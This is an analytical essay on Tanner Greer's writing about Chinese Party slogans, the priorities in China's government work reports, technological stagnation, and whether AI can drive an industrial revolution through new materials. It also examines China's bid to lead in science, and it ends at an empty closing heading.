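# The Scholar's Stage: Tanner Greer on Chinese strategy, technology and the AI race

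## The blog, its author and how he reads Chinese documents

The Scholar's Stage is the essay blog of Tanner Greer, an American writer on Chinese politics, history and strategy. Since 2022 he has written there, and for magazines and institutes, about how new technology affects economies and the balance of power. He has asked whether technical progress has stalled, why China's leaders expect science to rescue their economy, and how American Republicans differ over China. These writings bear on the claim that the United States and China are in an AI race, a contest to reach decisive AI capabilities first. That claim rests partly on an assumption about what Chinese leaders want. Greer has most to add on that assumption, because he works from what those leaders tell their own officials.

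Greer started the site around 2010 as a simple weblog. When he moved it from Google's Blogspot service to its own site, he thanked readers for a decade of support in *Welcome to the New Scholar's Stage*. The essays range from ancient Greek literature to American culture wars and the workings of the Communist Party of China, and Greer writes in *About This Site* that they "trend long and reflective". He has added a podcast about books that changed his guests' minds and a forum where paying members discuss his unfinished ideas. He describes his newsletter, on the publishing platform Substack, as a twice-monthly set of links, and says the essays appear mainly on the website.

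Greer earned a degree in history and politics at Brigham Young University–Hawaii in 2015 and worked as a journalist and essayist. In November 2022 he became the founding director of the Center for Strategic Translation, which translates and annotates Chinese Party and policy texts. Its parent body, the American Governance Foundation, also publishes the magazine Palladium. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, made him a non-resident fellow of its Asia Program on 30 July 2024 (*Announcing a New Asia Program Fellow*, 2024). He still holds that fellowship but has since moved to the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, where FPRI's profile, *Tanner Greer*, lists him as deputy director of the Open Source Observatory. CFR set up the observatory to acquire, digitise and translate Chinese-language material in bulk, so he is continuing his earlier work on a larger scale.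 In *About the Author*, Greer calls his spoken Mandarin passable and says he occasionally consults for government and private clients.

Some people who work on China policy plainly take Greer seriously. Bonnie Glaser interviewed him about a 2024 magazine article and the accompanying blog post for the German Marshall Fund's podcast episode *Xi Jinping and China's Techno-Industrial Drive*. The economics blog Marginal Revolution pointed its readers to the Center in the month it launched, in *The Center for Strategic Translation* (2022). City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, interviewed him about the Center in *Parsing China*. Only Glaser's interview concerns the blog, and these examples don't measure the blog's audience or any effect on policy.

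### Reading the Party through its slogans

Greer made the case for his method in *Why We Need the Center for Strategic Translation* (2022), an essay he wrote for Palladium when he launched the Center. He starts with the access that foreign scholars have lost. In the 1990s and 2000s they could fly to China, run surveys and talk to officials. Under Xi Jinping the archives have closed and the interviews have stopped. Scholars are left with published texts, which Western specialists also relied on during the Cold War, when people called the craft "Pekingology".

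Greer argues that there is reason to believe what the Chinese Communist Party publishes about itself, because its leaders need some 96 million members to work towards roughly the same goals and cannot arrange this in secret. So they compress their plans and judgements into slogans, repeat them in speeches, directives and daily propaganda, and leave lower officials to apply them to local circumstances. A fixed official phrase of this kind is called a *tifa*. Greer compares the result to Pentagon jargon, which is opaque to outsiders but simple enough for a 20-year-old lieutenant to act on. The argument assumes only that Chinese leaders do not routinely misdirect the people who carry out their orders, not that they are candid with foreigners.

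Howard Wang of RAND, an American research organisation, independently describes the same system in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (2025). According to Wang, a tifa expresses a political judgement, and Party media repeat it word for word because, in the Party's theory, rewording it would change the judgement. It comes from an identifiable leader or leading body and appears in documents sent to Party organs. Leaders often use a tifa to settle a tension between two aims by instructing everyone to pursue both. Officials repeat a new tifa to show loyalty, so if some do not, an analyst may suspect a dispute among top leaders.

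The Party rarely defines these phrases in plain language. To work out what one means, Greer reads the official definition alongside commentary by Chinese academics, notes which other slogans appear with it, compares how different agencies use it and looks up what it replaced. He told City Journal that more authoritative documents use more guarded language. Scholars with Party ties but no office write more plainly, but their opinions are not policy. He treats those opinions as evidence of a consensus among intellectuals only when dozens of scholars return to the same theme.

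Greer's example in Palladium relies mainly on comparison with older wording. Mao Zedong judged that "war and revolution" defined the world of his day, so China aided guerrillas abroad and built factories deep inland, where they might survive a world war. In 1984 Deng Xiaoping changed the theme of the times to "peace and development", a signal to officials that economic modernisation came before military modernisation. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the diplomatic and security apparatus debated whether to drop the phrase, and the Party kept it. Party leaders then added that the first two decades of the new century were a period of "strategic opportunity", in which China should join the world economy and invest the proceeds in its military power, science and technology.

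In October 2022 Xi changed the wording, telling the Party Congress that China had entered a period in which "strategic opportunities, risks, and challenges are concurrent". Greer concluded that the leadership no longer saw global economic integration as the theme of the times and would now give threats to Party rule as much attention as growth. He added that the full meaning would not be clear until lower-level bureaucracies had put the phrase into practice. Xinhua's *Report on the Work of the Government (III)* (2023) shows that five months later the premier used almost the same words in the Government Work Report, the annual statement of government priorities. This confirms that Xi's phrase had become official language. But the instruction the premier attached to it was to keep policies consistent, stable and targeted, which could have followed from nearly any view of the world, so his use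 of the phrase adds little to Greer's account of what it meant.

Readers can also misunderstand a slogan because it has been translated badly. In 2020 the US State Department's Policy Planning Office drew conclusions about China's long-term intentions partly from phrases in a speech by Xi. According to *Translation Matters*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the office had translated the phrases badly and out of context, and a more accurate version supports no particular conclusion about long-term goals. In May 2023 the news site Semafor reported a similar dispute over another slogan. An essay in Foreign Affairs had translated it as "dare to fight" and presented it as a sign that Xi was preparing for war. The scholars Todd Hall and Xiaoyu Pu thought this translation might be needlessly hyperbolic, though China's state news agency had used a similar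 one. Greer's Center tries to guard against such errors with introductory essays, footnotes and a glossary that traces each slogan's history. These help readers who don't know Chinese see why a phrase matters, but those readers still depend on the annotator's judgement.

### The order of tasks, 2023 to 2026

Greer pays attention to fixed phrases and to the order in which leaders list their tasks. His best-known analysis of this order covers the Government Work Reports of 2023 and 2024, which each contain a numbered list of the year's main tasks.

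In March 2023 the outgoing premier, Li Keqiang, listed expanding domestic demand first, giving priority to the recovery of consumption. Modernising the industrial system came second. Science had no item of its own. Research appeared under the industrial item, and education came eighth, grouped with housing and health care. A year later, in Xinhua's *Report on the Work of the Government (II)* (2024), the new premier, Li Qiang, put industrial modernisation first and joined it to "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth driven by advanced technology. Science and education came second, under their own heading, and domestic demand dropped to third.

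Western economists had been urging Beijing to cure slow growth by shifting income and spending towards households. In *Xi Jinping's Plan to Save China Through Science*, Greer (2024) read the new order as a rejection of this advice. He wrote that the question of how China would deal with its economic troubles had been answered "conclusively". In a Foreign Policy article published shortly before, he and Nancy Yu wrote that the state's "central task" was to create "an industrial and scientific system capable of pushing humanity to new technological frontiers". He thought this goal reflected the leadership's belief that a new technological revolution had begun.

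Anyone can check that the order changed, but the cause is less certain. A departing government issued the 2023 list just as China was emerging from Covid controls, when it was obviously desirable for shopping and travel to recover. The change of premier might also explain part of the difference, but probably not much, since Li Qiang presented his list as carrying out guidelines that the Party's Central Committee had adopted.

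The next two reports offer a better test, and both returned domestic demand to the top. The first is the 2025 report of the State Council, China's cabinet. The second is the premier's 2026 report, available in English as NPC Observer's *2026 Government Work Report* (2026).

| Year | First task | Second task | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Domestic demand | Industrial system | State-owned and private firms |
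| 2024 | Industrial system and new quality productive forces | Science and education | Domestic demand |
| 2025 | Consumption, investment and domestic demand | New quality productive forces and industrial system | Science and education |
| 2026 | Domestic market | New growth drivers | Self-reliance in science and technology |

The top item on the list kept its place for only a year. The annual order therefore seems more likely to reflect which problem looks most pressing for the coming twelve months than to identify the central task of the Chinese state. In early 2025 that problem was consumption, which the State Council called sluggish. The order of one list was not enough evidence to justify the word "conclusively".

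Greer's other technique, following a phrase from one document to the next, gives a steadier result. "New quality productive forces" does not occur in the 2023 recommendations. It entered a heading in 2024, stayed in one in 2025 when the item slipped to second place, and still appeared in the text of the second task in 2026. The draft five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the premier presented in the same 2026 speech, reverses this order, putting technology and industry first among the strategic tasks and the domestic economy second. Of the plan's 109 major projects, 28 serve new quality productive forces, more than any other group. This fits Wang's rule that a tifa's importance comes from its placement in Party documents, not from how often a speaker repeats it. It also suggests that Greer was right about the medium term, though he did not yet have this evidence. Even so, the plan's target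 of at least 7 percent annual growth in research spending is the same as in the previous plan and below the 10 percent that China actually averaged.

The contrast between demand and technology is also weaker than the headings suggest, because "domestic demand" in these reports covers investment as well as household spending. Under that heading in 2026, the premier promised 250 billion yuan in bonds to subsidise consumers who trade in old goods for new ones, and 800 billion for major national strategies and security capacity. He named new quality productive forces as one of the areas for investment. A report can therefore put demand first and still plan to spend a great deal on industry.

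The headings also don't show changes in spending or how well officials carry out policies. The trade-in money fell by a sixth from 300 billion yuan in 2025 while demand stayed in first place, although the government also created a 100-billion-yuan fund to support demand through loan subsidies and guarantees. The State Council conceded in 2025 that officials were carrying out some policies too slowly. A year later, after demand had been in first place for twelve months, the premier described the imbalance between strong supply and weak demand as "acute".

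Private belief is the hardest thing to see in these documents. Party leaders argue over a tifa in internal channels and publish it once they have reached what Wang calls ostensible consensus, so the public text doesn't show who had doubts. An official who repeats it may be convinced or merely careful. The premier also addresses people outside the bureaucracy. The 2025 report includes an instruction to shape positive public expectations, and promising to put consumers first is one way to do that. Greer allows for some of this by comparing state policies with leaders' speeches and the wider Chinese debate. In 2024 he pointed to the promotion of industrial technocrats to high Party office and to the previous five-year plan's commitment to a "whole-of-nation system" for innovation. Such appointments and institutions take a government more effort than reordering a list, and they are the stronger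 part of his case.

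## Can AI cause an industrial revolution? Greer's 2022 essay and later doubts

Greer has no doubt that China's leaders mean to lead a technological revolution. In *China and the Future of Science*, a 2026 speech published on The Scholar's Stage, he calls their commitment to scientific achievement ironclad. He is much less sure that a revolution is coming, or that computers could cause one. He gave his reasons in an August 2022 essay on the site, *Has Technological Progress Stalled?*, and applied them to AI two years later. If he is right, the economic gains from winning an AI race could be much smaller than the competitors expect.

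### Thiel's stagnation and Smil's exception

Greer wrote the 2022 essay in response to an interview that the investor Peter Thiel gave to the online magazine UnHerd. Thiel holds that technological progress has stagnated since at least the 1970s. He considers computers and the internet a narrow exception and sees little change in "the world of atoms". He once opened a book review by asking whether airliners fly any faster than they did in the 1950s. Greer answers that planes have become slower, though tickets are easier to buy. Thiel also blames stagnation for most of America's social strife, a claim Greer left for a second essay.

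Greer's main complaint is that Thiel isn't pessimistic enough. He had formed his view about a decade earlier by reading Vaclav Smil, a Czech-Canadian scholar of energy. Smil describes all human activity in terms of energy, since growing food, lighting a room and moving a truck all use it. Greer concludes that modern "wealth is our energy consumption", packaged as goods and services, rather than just something that rising energy use made possible.

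In *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005), Smil argues that the decades from 1867 to 1914 were unlike any others in history. He imagines aliens watching the Earth from a great distance, interested in material change rather than art or empires. They would notice the spread of farming, which took millennia. Much later they would see the planet's night side light up and its brown and green surfaces turn grey because of things people had invented within a single lifetime. Smil's fairly short list of these inventions includes steam turbines, internal combustion engines, electric motors, transformers, reinforced concrete, aluminium smelting and synthetic ammonia. Among purely twentieth-century inventions, he ranks only nuclear fission, rocketry and solid-state electronics as their equals. Greer adds that the things people have made now outweigh all living matter, as Emily Elhacham and colleagues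 reported in Nature in 2020, and that most of that mass consists of materials from Smil's period.

Smil's second book on the subject, *Transforming the Twentieth Century* (2006), contains another thought experiment. The best engineers of 1800 could not have understood the electric grid of 1900, but Thomas Edison and Nikola Tesla would have recognised nearly every major component of a late twentieth-century grid. Car engines still run on the four-stroke cycle, and builders still use structural steel and reinforced concrete for skyscrapers.

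One reader parodied Greer's essay by arguing that nobody develops between the ages of ten and fifteen, since their organs, limbs and biochemistry stay the same. The reader has a point, because a familiar design is good evidence of when something was invented but poor evidence of how much later improvements were worth. Edison would have recognised a modern power station and might still have been astonished by its efficiency.

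Smil's dates also make it harder to find someone to blame. Thiel seems to place the turning point in the 1960s, with the counterculture and the movement against nuclear power, but by then the decisive inventions Smil identifies were already half a century old. Americans in the 1950s were finally getting, on a mass scale, what earlier generations had invented, and by the 1970s they had realised the main gains. Greer considers blaming universities, because the great inventions came before the age of academic science. He finds it at least as likely that nobody is to blame. The period of great inventions may have been extraordinary, in which case nobody should treat it as a baseline for the future.

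The Roots of Progress' *Clarifications on tech stagnation* defines stagnation more cautiously, as a slowdown in advanced countries relative to the peak growth of about a century ago. The thesis includes neither a forecast nor a single cause. Nintil's *The Great Stagnation* accepts that growth in total factor productivity has slowed. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain, and economists often read it as a measure of technology. But Nintil finds no point at which progress slowed across all technologies. Solar panels and batteries have kept improving, and single-cell sequencing has become a new field since 2009. Nintil concedes that breakthroughs are harder to count than falling prices, and suggests that the productivity slowdown could come from worse institutions or lower fertility. Greer therefore needs an argument beyond the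 slowdown itself to show that digital technology is economically weak.

### Greer's test

Greer begins his argument with the three industrial revolutions into which economic historians sometimes divide the modern era. Between about 1760 and 1820, steam and water power brought factory production to textiles and other light industry. Electricity, engines and steel followed in the late nineteenth century. The digital revolution, which historians often date from 1970 to 2000, replaced mechanical and analogue devices with digital electronics.

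Anyone who believes in stagnation has to explain why the digital revolution ranks lower. Greer does so by judging all three revolutions in material terms. Information technology can make an economy more efficient, but it doesn't change the economy's materials or energy supply. Following Smil, he also ranks the age of steam lower. An ordinary Englishman of 1820 lived more like a peasant of 1500 than like a worker of 1900, and even the most advanced countries still relied on animals for most of their economic activity.

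Greer used this history to judge which technologies could cause another boom. "Double-digit GDP growth means transforming the physical basis of an entire society," he wrote, as when concrete replaced mud, steel replaced wood and cars replaced carts. Another boom would therefore require new building materials, new ways to move things or new sources of energy. For this reason he called himself "bearish" on the long-run economic impact of supercomputers. He thought that they, like other information technologies, only "coordinate, organize, and calibrate existing modes of production". A better logistics program, for instance, sends the same trucks along shorter routes. He had more hope for nanotechnology and bioengineered materials, though he said he lacked the technical knowledge to judge how close they were.

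Greer's test is stricter than the history he bases it on. Smil's list of great inventions includes recorded sound, photographic film and the linotype machine, a device for setting type, all of which handle information. Solid-state electronics, one of his three great inventions of the twentieth century, is the basis of both the modern computer and the solar cell, so the science of the digital age has already produced a way of generating energy. Smil doesn't separate matter from information as sharply as Greer does, though he is not an enthusiast for the digital age, and Greer quotes him mocking "the zealots of electronic faith".

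Double-digit growth is an odd standard, too. Countries have sustained it mostly while catching up, as China did by adopting materials and machines invented elsewhere long before. If a technology raised growth in the richest countries from 2 percent a year to 5, their output would double in about 14 years instead of 35. That would transform the balance of power, even though 5 percent is well below Greer's figure.

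### AI as a route to new materials

Greer returned to the subject in 2024, in a blog post accompanying his Foreign Policy article with Nancy Yu. He and Yu had written in the article that AI might plausibly give China the new source of growth it needed if forecasts of AI's potential were even "remotely accurate". In the post, Greer called the article's inconclusive ending "a bit weaselly" and attributed it to his own uncertainty. His opinion of the Chinese plan depended partly on how much AI would do for the economy, which he had doubts about.

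Greer could see only one way for AI to cause disruption on the scale of an industrial revolution, by unlocking advances in more fundamental industries such as energy or materials science. His example was a future in which builders replace the steel in skyscrapers with synthetic spider silk. He wrote that AI might make that possible, but that most people who predict its economic effects prefer to talk about other things.

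Greer's view had changed since 2022, when he dismissed supercomputers because their role in the economy is to organise production. He now allowed that a computer system could matter because of the discoveries it helps people make. We cannot tell from Smil's history whether AI will make such discoveries, because nothing in it resembles a machine that does research.

Calvin McCarter, who writes a Substack newsletter, took up this possibility in a comment on Greer's post. He thinks AI is the most likely route to the physical advances Greer has in mind. In his view, such advances will require better models of complex, emergent phenomena, meaning those that arise from the interaction of many parts, and only AI can model them. He also thinks China and the United States are fairly evenly matched in a race to use AI in this way. He argues for both claims in his essay *On AI, biology, and China's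 prospects for…*, which begins from Greer's scepticism about digital technology.

Biology offers an example of what McCarter means. The Biologist's *The new era of predictive biology* describes an approach in which researchers train models on past experiments to predict the results of future ones. They assume that different measurements of a living system share much information, so a model could, for example, predict a cell's shape from its pattern of gene activity. With a good enough model, a laboratory could test thousands of designs on a computer and make only the most promising.

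McCarter's "only" goes too far, because scientists simulated weather and other emergent phenomena with physical equations long before modern AI. The more serious difficulty is that a predicted material still has to be made. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that data, the speed of the physical world and the complexity of living things limit the use of intelligence in biology. Amodei has suggested that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. AI would help scientists choose what to test, but they would still have to wait for cells to grow. Asimov Press argues that progress at the pace Amodei suggests would require much faster experiments and better datasets.

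### Must growth come from matter and energy?

Greer's test depends on his claim that wealth is energy consumption. Economists instead measure output by the inflation-adjusted market value of goods and services, which can grow even when energy use does not. The American economy has grown by more than half since 2000, while the country's energy use has barely changed. Some of the gap exists because Americans import goods whose production uses energy abroad. But people will also pay for better software or medical treatment even if it takes no more energy to produce.

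AI could also raise output by adding labour. A common simplified model of the economy shows how:

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Here Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour and A is total factor productivity. Suppose AI systems did as much work as the existing workforce, so that L doubled while everything else stayed the same. Output would be multiplied by 2^0.6, a rise of about 52 percent, without any new material or source of energy. For added labour alone to raise output by 10 percent a year, the effective workforce would have to grow by about 17 percent a year.

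AI of this kind would do more than coordinate existing production. Greer's own list of real transformations includes "sweat to dynamos", and electrical machinery mattered partly because it took over physical work from people. Machines that took over mental work could matter for a similar reason. They could also raise A by making research cheaper. That research might lead to the new materials Greer wants, better medicines, or better ways of running a factory.

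The same model also supports part of Greer's argument. Output rises by only half when labour doubles, because twice as many workers have to share the same machines. The formula also treats all labour as interchangeable, but an AI system that can draft a contract can't pour concrete. Physical work that is essential and still slow holds back the rest of the economy. AI itself needs chips, buildings and electricity. So growth can begin without a new material or energy source, but it is hard to see how it could stay above 10 percent for decades without far more materials and energy. Greer's premise is too strong as a general theory of growth, but it is more convincing for the kind of boom he has in mind.

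Spending on AI can raise GDP before AI has made anyone more productive. When a company builds a data centre, the construction counts towards output straight away. Statisticians subtract imports, so money spent on imported chips and other equipment adds nothing to domestic GDP. None of this spending helps AI pass Greer's test, because it reflects what a data centre costs to build rather than what it does once finished.

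Productivity figures from the first few years would not settle the question either. Greer writes that ordinary Americans were still receiving the benefits of pre-1914 inventions in the 1950s. Anyone measuring the gains from electricity a few years after the first power stations opened would have found them small.

Work on proteins is closer to what Greer asked for. The biochemist David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design, the use of computers to devise proteins that do not exist in nature. Specialised AI models now help scientists propose protein sequences and choose which ones to make. This doesn't meet Greer's test yet, because a protein that binds to its target may be useful in a drug or a sensor but can't serve as a structural material for something like a bridge.

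Still, Greer's own example of a revolutionary material, spider silk, is a protein, so it depends on the same branch of science. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Materials That Learn* (2026), a speaker said scientists had already made a library of artificial proteins. Some proteins can attach to inorganic materials and change their electronic properties, and the components of a protein material can replace themselves over time.

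To compete with steel, a designed protein would also have to be cheap by the tonne. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) describes a future in which biology supplies more of the world economy's physical inputs, which it says would require cheaper biomanufacturing. In *The difference between the US and Chinese industrial biotech ecosystems*, van der Kley finds that American companies mostly use AI in biology as software, while China is betting that AI can serve manufacturing. Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs, for instance, has $600 million for a drug-design model, while American biomanufacturers have been struggling. If Greer's test is the right one, China has made the better bet. A lead in AI models will then be worth less than McCarter's even match suggests, unless the leader can also make what the models design.

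## China's plan to lead a technological revolution: the 2024 essays and the 2026 speech

Western economists who wanted Beijing to support household spending could not see why its leaders answered slow growth with plans for laboratories and factories. Greer wrote in May 2024 that the policy seemed to these critics a bit like using a wrench to cook an egg. He doubted that the Politburo, the couple of dozen people who lead the Party, had missed something so obvious, so he looked for a belief that would make the policy sensible. He and Nancy Yu, a research assistant at the Center for Strategic Translation, had described that belief in their Foreign Policy article of 30 April, *Xi Believes China Can Win a Scientific Revolution*.

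### The Party's theory of history

According to Greer and Yu, Chinese leaders think the course of modern history depends on a few moments when new technology overturns the economic order. The Party calls each one a round of "techno-scientific revolution and industrial transformation". Britain led the age of steam and dominated the nineteenth century, and the United States led the next revolution and dominated the twentieth.

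Greer breaks the theory into three premises. The first is that science and technology matter more than anything else to a country's strength and growth. The second is that they advance in leaps, and whoever leaps first gains a disproportionate share of wealth and power. The third is that the next leap has already begun.

Xi Jinping explained most of this to a gathering of Chinese scientists in 2016. He said technological revolutions "profoundly change the global development pattern", and that countries which seize them quickly gain economic, scientific and military strength. China had missed such revolutions "time and again", he said, and had fallen from a world power to a country that others bullied. Greer and Yu had evidently described a settled belief, because Xi returned to the subject two months after their article appeared. In his *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference* (2024), he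 said that a new revolution was under way and called high technology "the front line and main battlefield of international competition".

Their other evidence is less direct. In 1991 Wang Huning, then an academic and now the fourth-ranking member of the Politburo Standing Committee, published *America Against America*. Awed by American material wealth, he wrote that anyone who wanted to overtake the Americans must "surpass them in science and technology". The book shows that the idea is much older than China's present economic troubles, though it can't show what the leadership thinks today.

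A more recent source is a chapter by analysts at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank attached to China's main intelligence agency. They looked for general laws behind the rise and fall of great powers and concluded that countries rise by mastering new technologies. Greer's Center translated the chapter, and the Center's editors noted that it leaves out military strategy, alliances, taxation, financial crises, corruption and civil war, among other things. Greer found it remarkable that intelligence analysts writing a book about national security had in effect treated national power as a function of total factor productivity. He added that CICIR does not speak for the whole Chinese system, and that other Chinese authors write plenty about conventional security.

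The theory has weaknesses as history. Xi's account suggests that the Qing dynasty fell behind because it failed to seize a revolution, and Greer and Yu say most Chinese believe it refused to see one. But the Qing began importing Western technology for its army and industry in the 1860s, as the newsletter ChinaTalk's *Why Science Dominates China's Political Culture* recounts, so recognising the revolution was not enough. The country that invents a technology also doesn't always benefit most from it. German engineers built the first practical petrol cars and German chemists invented synthetic ammonia, yet the United States became the leading industrial power. These weaknesses don't undermine Greer's explanation of Chinese policy, since leaders can act on a mistaken theory, but they do make the policy less likely to work.

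### Two bets and a long wait

Greer and Yu write that China's leaders are making two bets: that the world is about to go through an economic transition as large as the Industrial Revolution, and that China will lead it. Greer's doubts about whether AI can transform the physical economy concern the first bet. He and Yu cited some early successes on the second, including China's world lead in electric vehicle sales, the advanced chips Huawei's suppliers were building, and a Bloomberg Economics estimate that high technology might contribute more to the economy than real estate by 2026. That last comparison slightly overstates technology's progress, because the property sector was shrinking.

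They also warned of a twentieth-century precedent. The Soviet Union had hoped to lead the computer revolution, and the Eastern Bloc to become the world's best high-end manufacturer. Their new products could not compete on price with those of East Asia or the West. By the 1980s one communist government after another had to accept austerity, and then collapsed. The Party blames the Soviet collapse on corruption, liberal ideas and foreign subversion, so its officials hear little about economies that failed because their leaders expected too much of new technology.

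Readers of Greer's post argued about this comparison. One thought the Soviets had failed because their institutions were bad at innovation, and that they would have fallen behind even faster if they had ignored technology. Another replied that Eastern European governments had borrowed heavily to build new industries and that the debt had destroyed them. China faces less of that danger because it lends more to the rest of the world than it borrows. Its first bet could also fail without ruining it, because cheaper batteries and better machine tools are worth having even if no revolution follows, though China would have given up money it could have spent on households.

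Greer also drew a conclusion about war that he had left out of the article for lack of space. American strategists argue about whether China will be ready for war by 2027. The answer affects whether the US Navy can retire ships now to buy better ones later, and how much the United States can do for Ukraine. Greer reasoned that China could not achieve technological dominance by 2027 and would not know for years whether it was leading the revolution. He wrote that China's plan "succeeds most readily if those are years of peace."

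The official timetable supports him, since Xi's target date for making China a scientific and technological power is 2035. But China could still go to war even if its plan would benefit from peace. Xi could prefer to wait and still fight over Taiwan if he thought he was about to lose it permanently. China could also be ready for war in 2027 without intending to start one. The Party's theory could itself make a conflict more likely, because leaders who think that missing a technological revolution once led to their country's subjugation may see a foreign attempt to cut off its supply of advanced chips as a grave threat.

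### A new purpose for the Party

By March 2026 Greer was making a stronger claim, in a speech to a private gathering of American technologists that he published on The Scholar's Stage. He said a Leninist party needs a goal to hold it together, and compared the party to the bus in the film *Speed*, which will blow up if it slows below 50 miles per hour. Under Mao the goal was first to seize power and then to wage class struggle. From the 1980s it was to get rich. Now, Greer said, it is to lead humanity through the next technological revolution, and China will be "the greatest scientific power the world has ever seen—or bust".

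Greer qualifies this in a long footnote, noting that the Party's formal "Basic Line" still makes economic construction the central task, as it has since the 1980s. He thinks Xi has kept the words but changed their meaning. Xi declared in 2022 that innovation holds the core position in China's modernisation. In October 2025, when he explained the Party's proposals for the new five-year plan, he called self-reliance in science and technology "the most important thing" for high-quality development.

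These statements are good evidence that technology has become the Party's favourite means of modernising China, but weaker evidence that it has become the Party's purpose. When Xi addressed scientists on 8 July 2026, he told them to support and lead "Chinese modernization", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), and gave the 2035 goal as becoming "a leading country in science and technology". In 2024 he had asked for capabilities "among the best in the world". He has sometimes been more ambitious. In an earlier speech, *Strive to Become the World’s Primary Center for Science*, he wanted China to be the world's main centre of science, but even that falls short of "or bust". By Greer's own account, the Party has also changed its goal three times without collapsing.

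### Counting China's science

Much of the speech gives figures meant to show how serious China is. The Leiden Ranking counts how many papers each university publishes that are among the most-cited tenth in their field. In the late 2000s, six of its top ten universities were American. Now eight are Chinese, with Zhejiang University in first place, and the only American one is Harvard, in third. Greer also counted Chinese institutions in all of the top 25 places for chemistry and 19 of the top 20 for the geosciences in the Nature Index, which tracks articles in leading journals. China also trains seven times as many engineers a year as the United States and nearly twice as many PhDs in science and engineering.

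Greer took another figure from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. He said that in 66 of 74 advanced technologies, most of the institutions publishing the highest-impact research are Chinese. But the 66 in The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) are the technologies in which China publishes more high-impact papers than any other country, which it can do without having most of the top institutions. In extended reality, for example, China leads, but the top institution is in Singapore and ASPI considers the risk of a Chinese monopoly low.

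ASPI rates that risk as high only when one country has at least eight of the top ten institutions and more than three times the output of its nearest rival. China met this stricter test in 33 technologies, so Chinese institutions are a majority of the top ten in those 33. They may also be a majority in others, but the figure of 66 doesn't measure that.

The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026) and the June tables of the Nature Index (2026), both published since the speech, show China still gaining.

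| Measure | Data to 2024 | Data to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies in which China leads, of 74 | 66 | 69 |
| Technologies with a high risk of Chinese monopoly | 33 | 41 |
| Chinese institutions in the Nature Index top ten | 8 | 9 |

The change is larger than it looks because ASPI counts papers over five years, and four of those years are the same in both editions. But the United States had led only narrowly in the three technologies where it lost the lead, so a small change was enough. Greer had named the biosciences as the one field where Americans were still ahead. China Daily (2026) reports that China now ranks first in biological sciences as well, while the United States leads in health sciences. In the same year, the Nature Index changed how it assigns articles to subjects, which may account for part of that shift.

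Greer expected his audience to object that paper counts leave out classified work and the research that companies keep to themselves. They might also object that Chinese scientists are under great pressure to publish, and that some cheat or join citation cartels, groups whose members cite one another to look influential. Greer replied that such critics had "lost the thread" and that "history is made by the trend-line". He compared them to people who list the flaws of each new AI model and overlook how much better it is than the models of four years earlier.

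This reply works for any error that stays the same size. If cartels had inflated China's count by a fifth in both 2005 and 2025, the growth between those years would be just as large as reported. The reply fails if the error has grown. Scientists tend to cite their compatriots, so a country that adds many scientists will collect more citations even if its papers don't improve. Xi evidently worries about incentives too, since in both 2024 and 2026 he told officials to stop judging researchers only by their papers, job titles, degrees and awards.

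The Nature Index offers a stronger answer to the charge of citation cartels because it doesn't count citations. It credits institutions for articles in journals that an independent group of researchers selected, and China dominates there too, which is hard to explain with cartels. But published papers can't show what companies and armies are discovering in private, and Greer's reply doesn't answer that objection.

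Size also helps in most of these rankings. Greer concedes in a footnote that measures based on the share of a university's papers that are highly cited are "far friendlier to the United States". Across ASPI's 74 technologies, more of the researchers who wrote the most-cited 1 percent of papers work in the United States than in any other country, though ASPI traces only those with a public profile in one database.

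### From papers to products

A count of good papers, however accurate, would not show that they make a country richer or stronger, so Greer gives three examples from Chinese industry. Chinese researchers began to dominate academic work on batteries more than a decade ago, and China now makes 80 percent of the world's battery cells. They took the lead in factory automation research at about the same time, and Chinese firms now buy more robots than the rest of the world combined. China also has 102 nuclear reactors in operation or under construction, up from fewer than 30 fifteen years ago, and is the only country where the unit cost of building them has fallen over the past decade.

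The battery example is the best of the three because China makes and sells batteries. Chinese factories can buy robots that didn't come from Chinese research. A state that orders dozens of reactors can lower their cost through repetition and cheap loans, whatever its physicists publish. The government supported both research and production in all three industries, so that support may explain both the papers and the factories. Research can also follow industry, since a country with large battery companies has more reason to study batteries.

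Greer chose industries in which China had already succeeded. A fairer test would include fields where China leads in papers and measure how often products followed. One such field is generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, where ASPI gives China its high monopoly rating. Yet in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on a July 2026 conference, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group described Chinese models as "approaching the frontier" and closing the gap with their American competitors, which means they were still behind. Paper counts are least informative in this field because companies build the best models and publish little about their methods.

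A similar caution applies to materials. Greer said that nine of the ten leading institutions in advanced composite materials are Chinese, but in June 2024 Xi listed advanced materials among China's technological bottlenecks, along with integrated circuits, machine tools and scientific instruments.

Xi was blunter in his July 2026 speech to scientists, *在国家科学技术奖励大会、两院院士大会、中国科协第十一次全国代表大会上的讲话*. He said that turning too little research into products had always been a prominent problem for China, and called for centres to test early ideas and pilot plants to try them on a larger scale. China's research spending had reached 2.8 percent of GDP in 2025, passing the average for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, for the first time. But Xi complained that some of the money was wasted or paid for duplicate work, and he promised to punish corruption in equipment purchasing. Greer had cited China's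 superb laboratory equipment as a sign of its commitment, and it is one, but Xi's complaints suggest that the money has bought less science than it could have.

Greer makes a sounder point when he says that even if political or economic trouble stopped China's rise, the country would still have its trained scientists and laboratories. It would therefore be unwise for American policy to rely on a Chinese crisis to restore the old order in science. A long crisis could deprive those laboratories of money, but it would take years to undo what China has built.

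### Where AI fits

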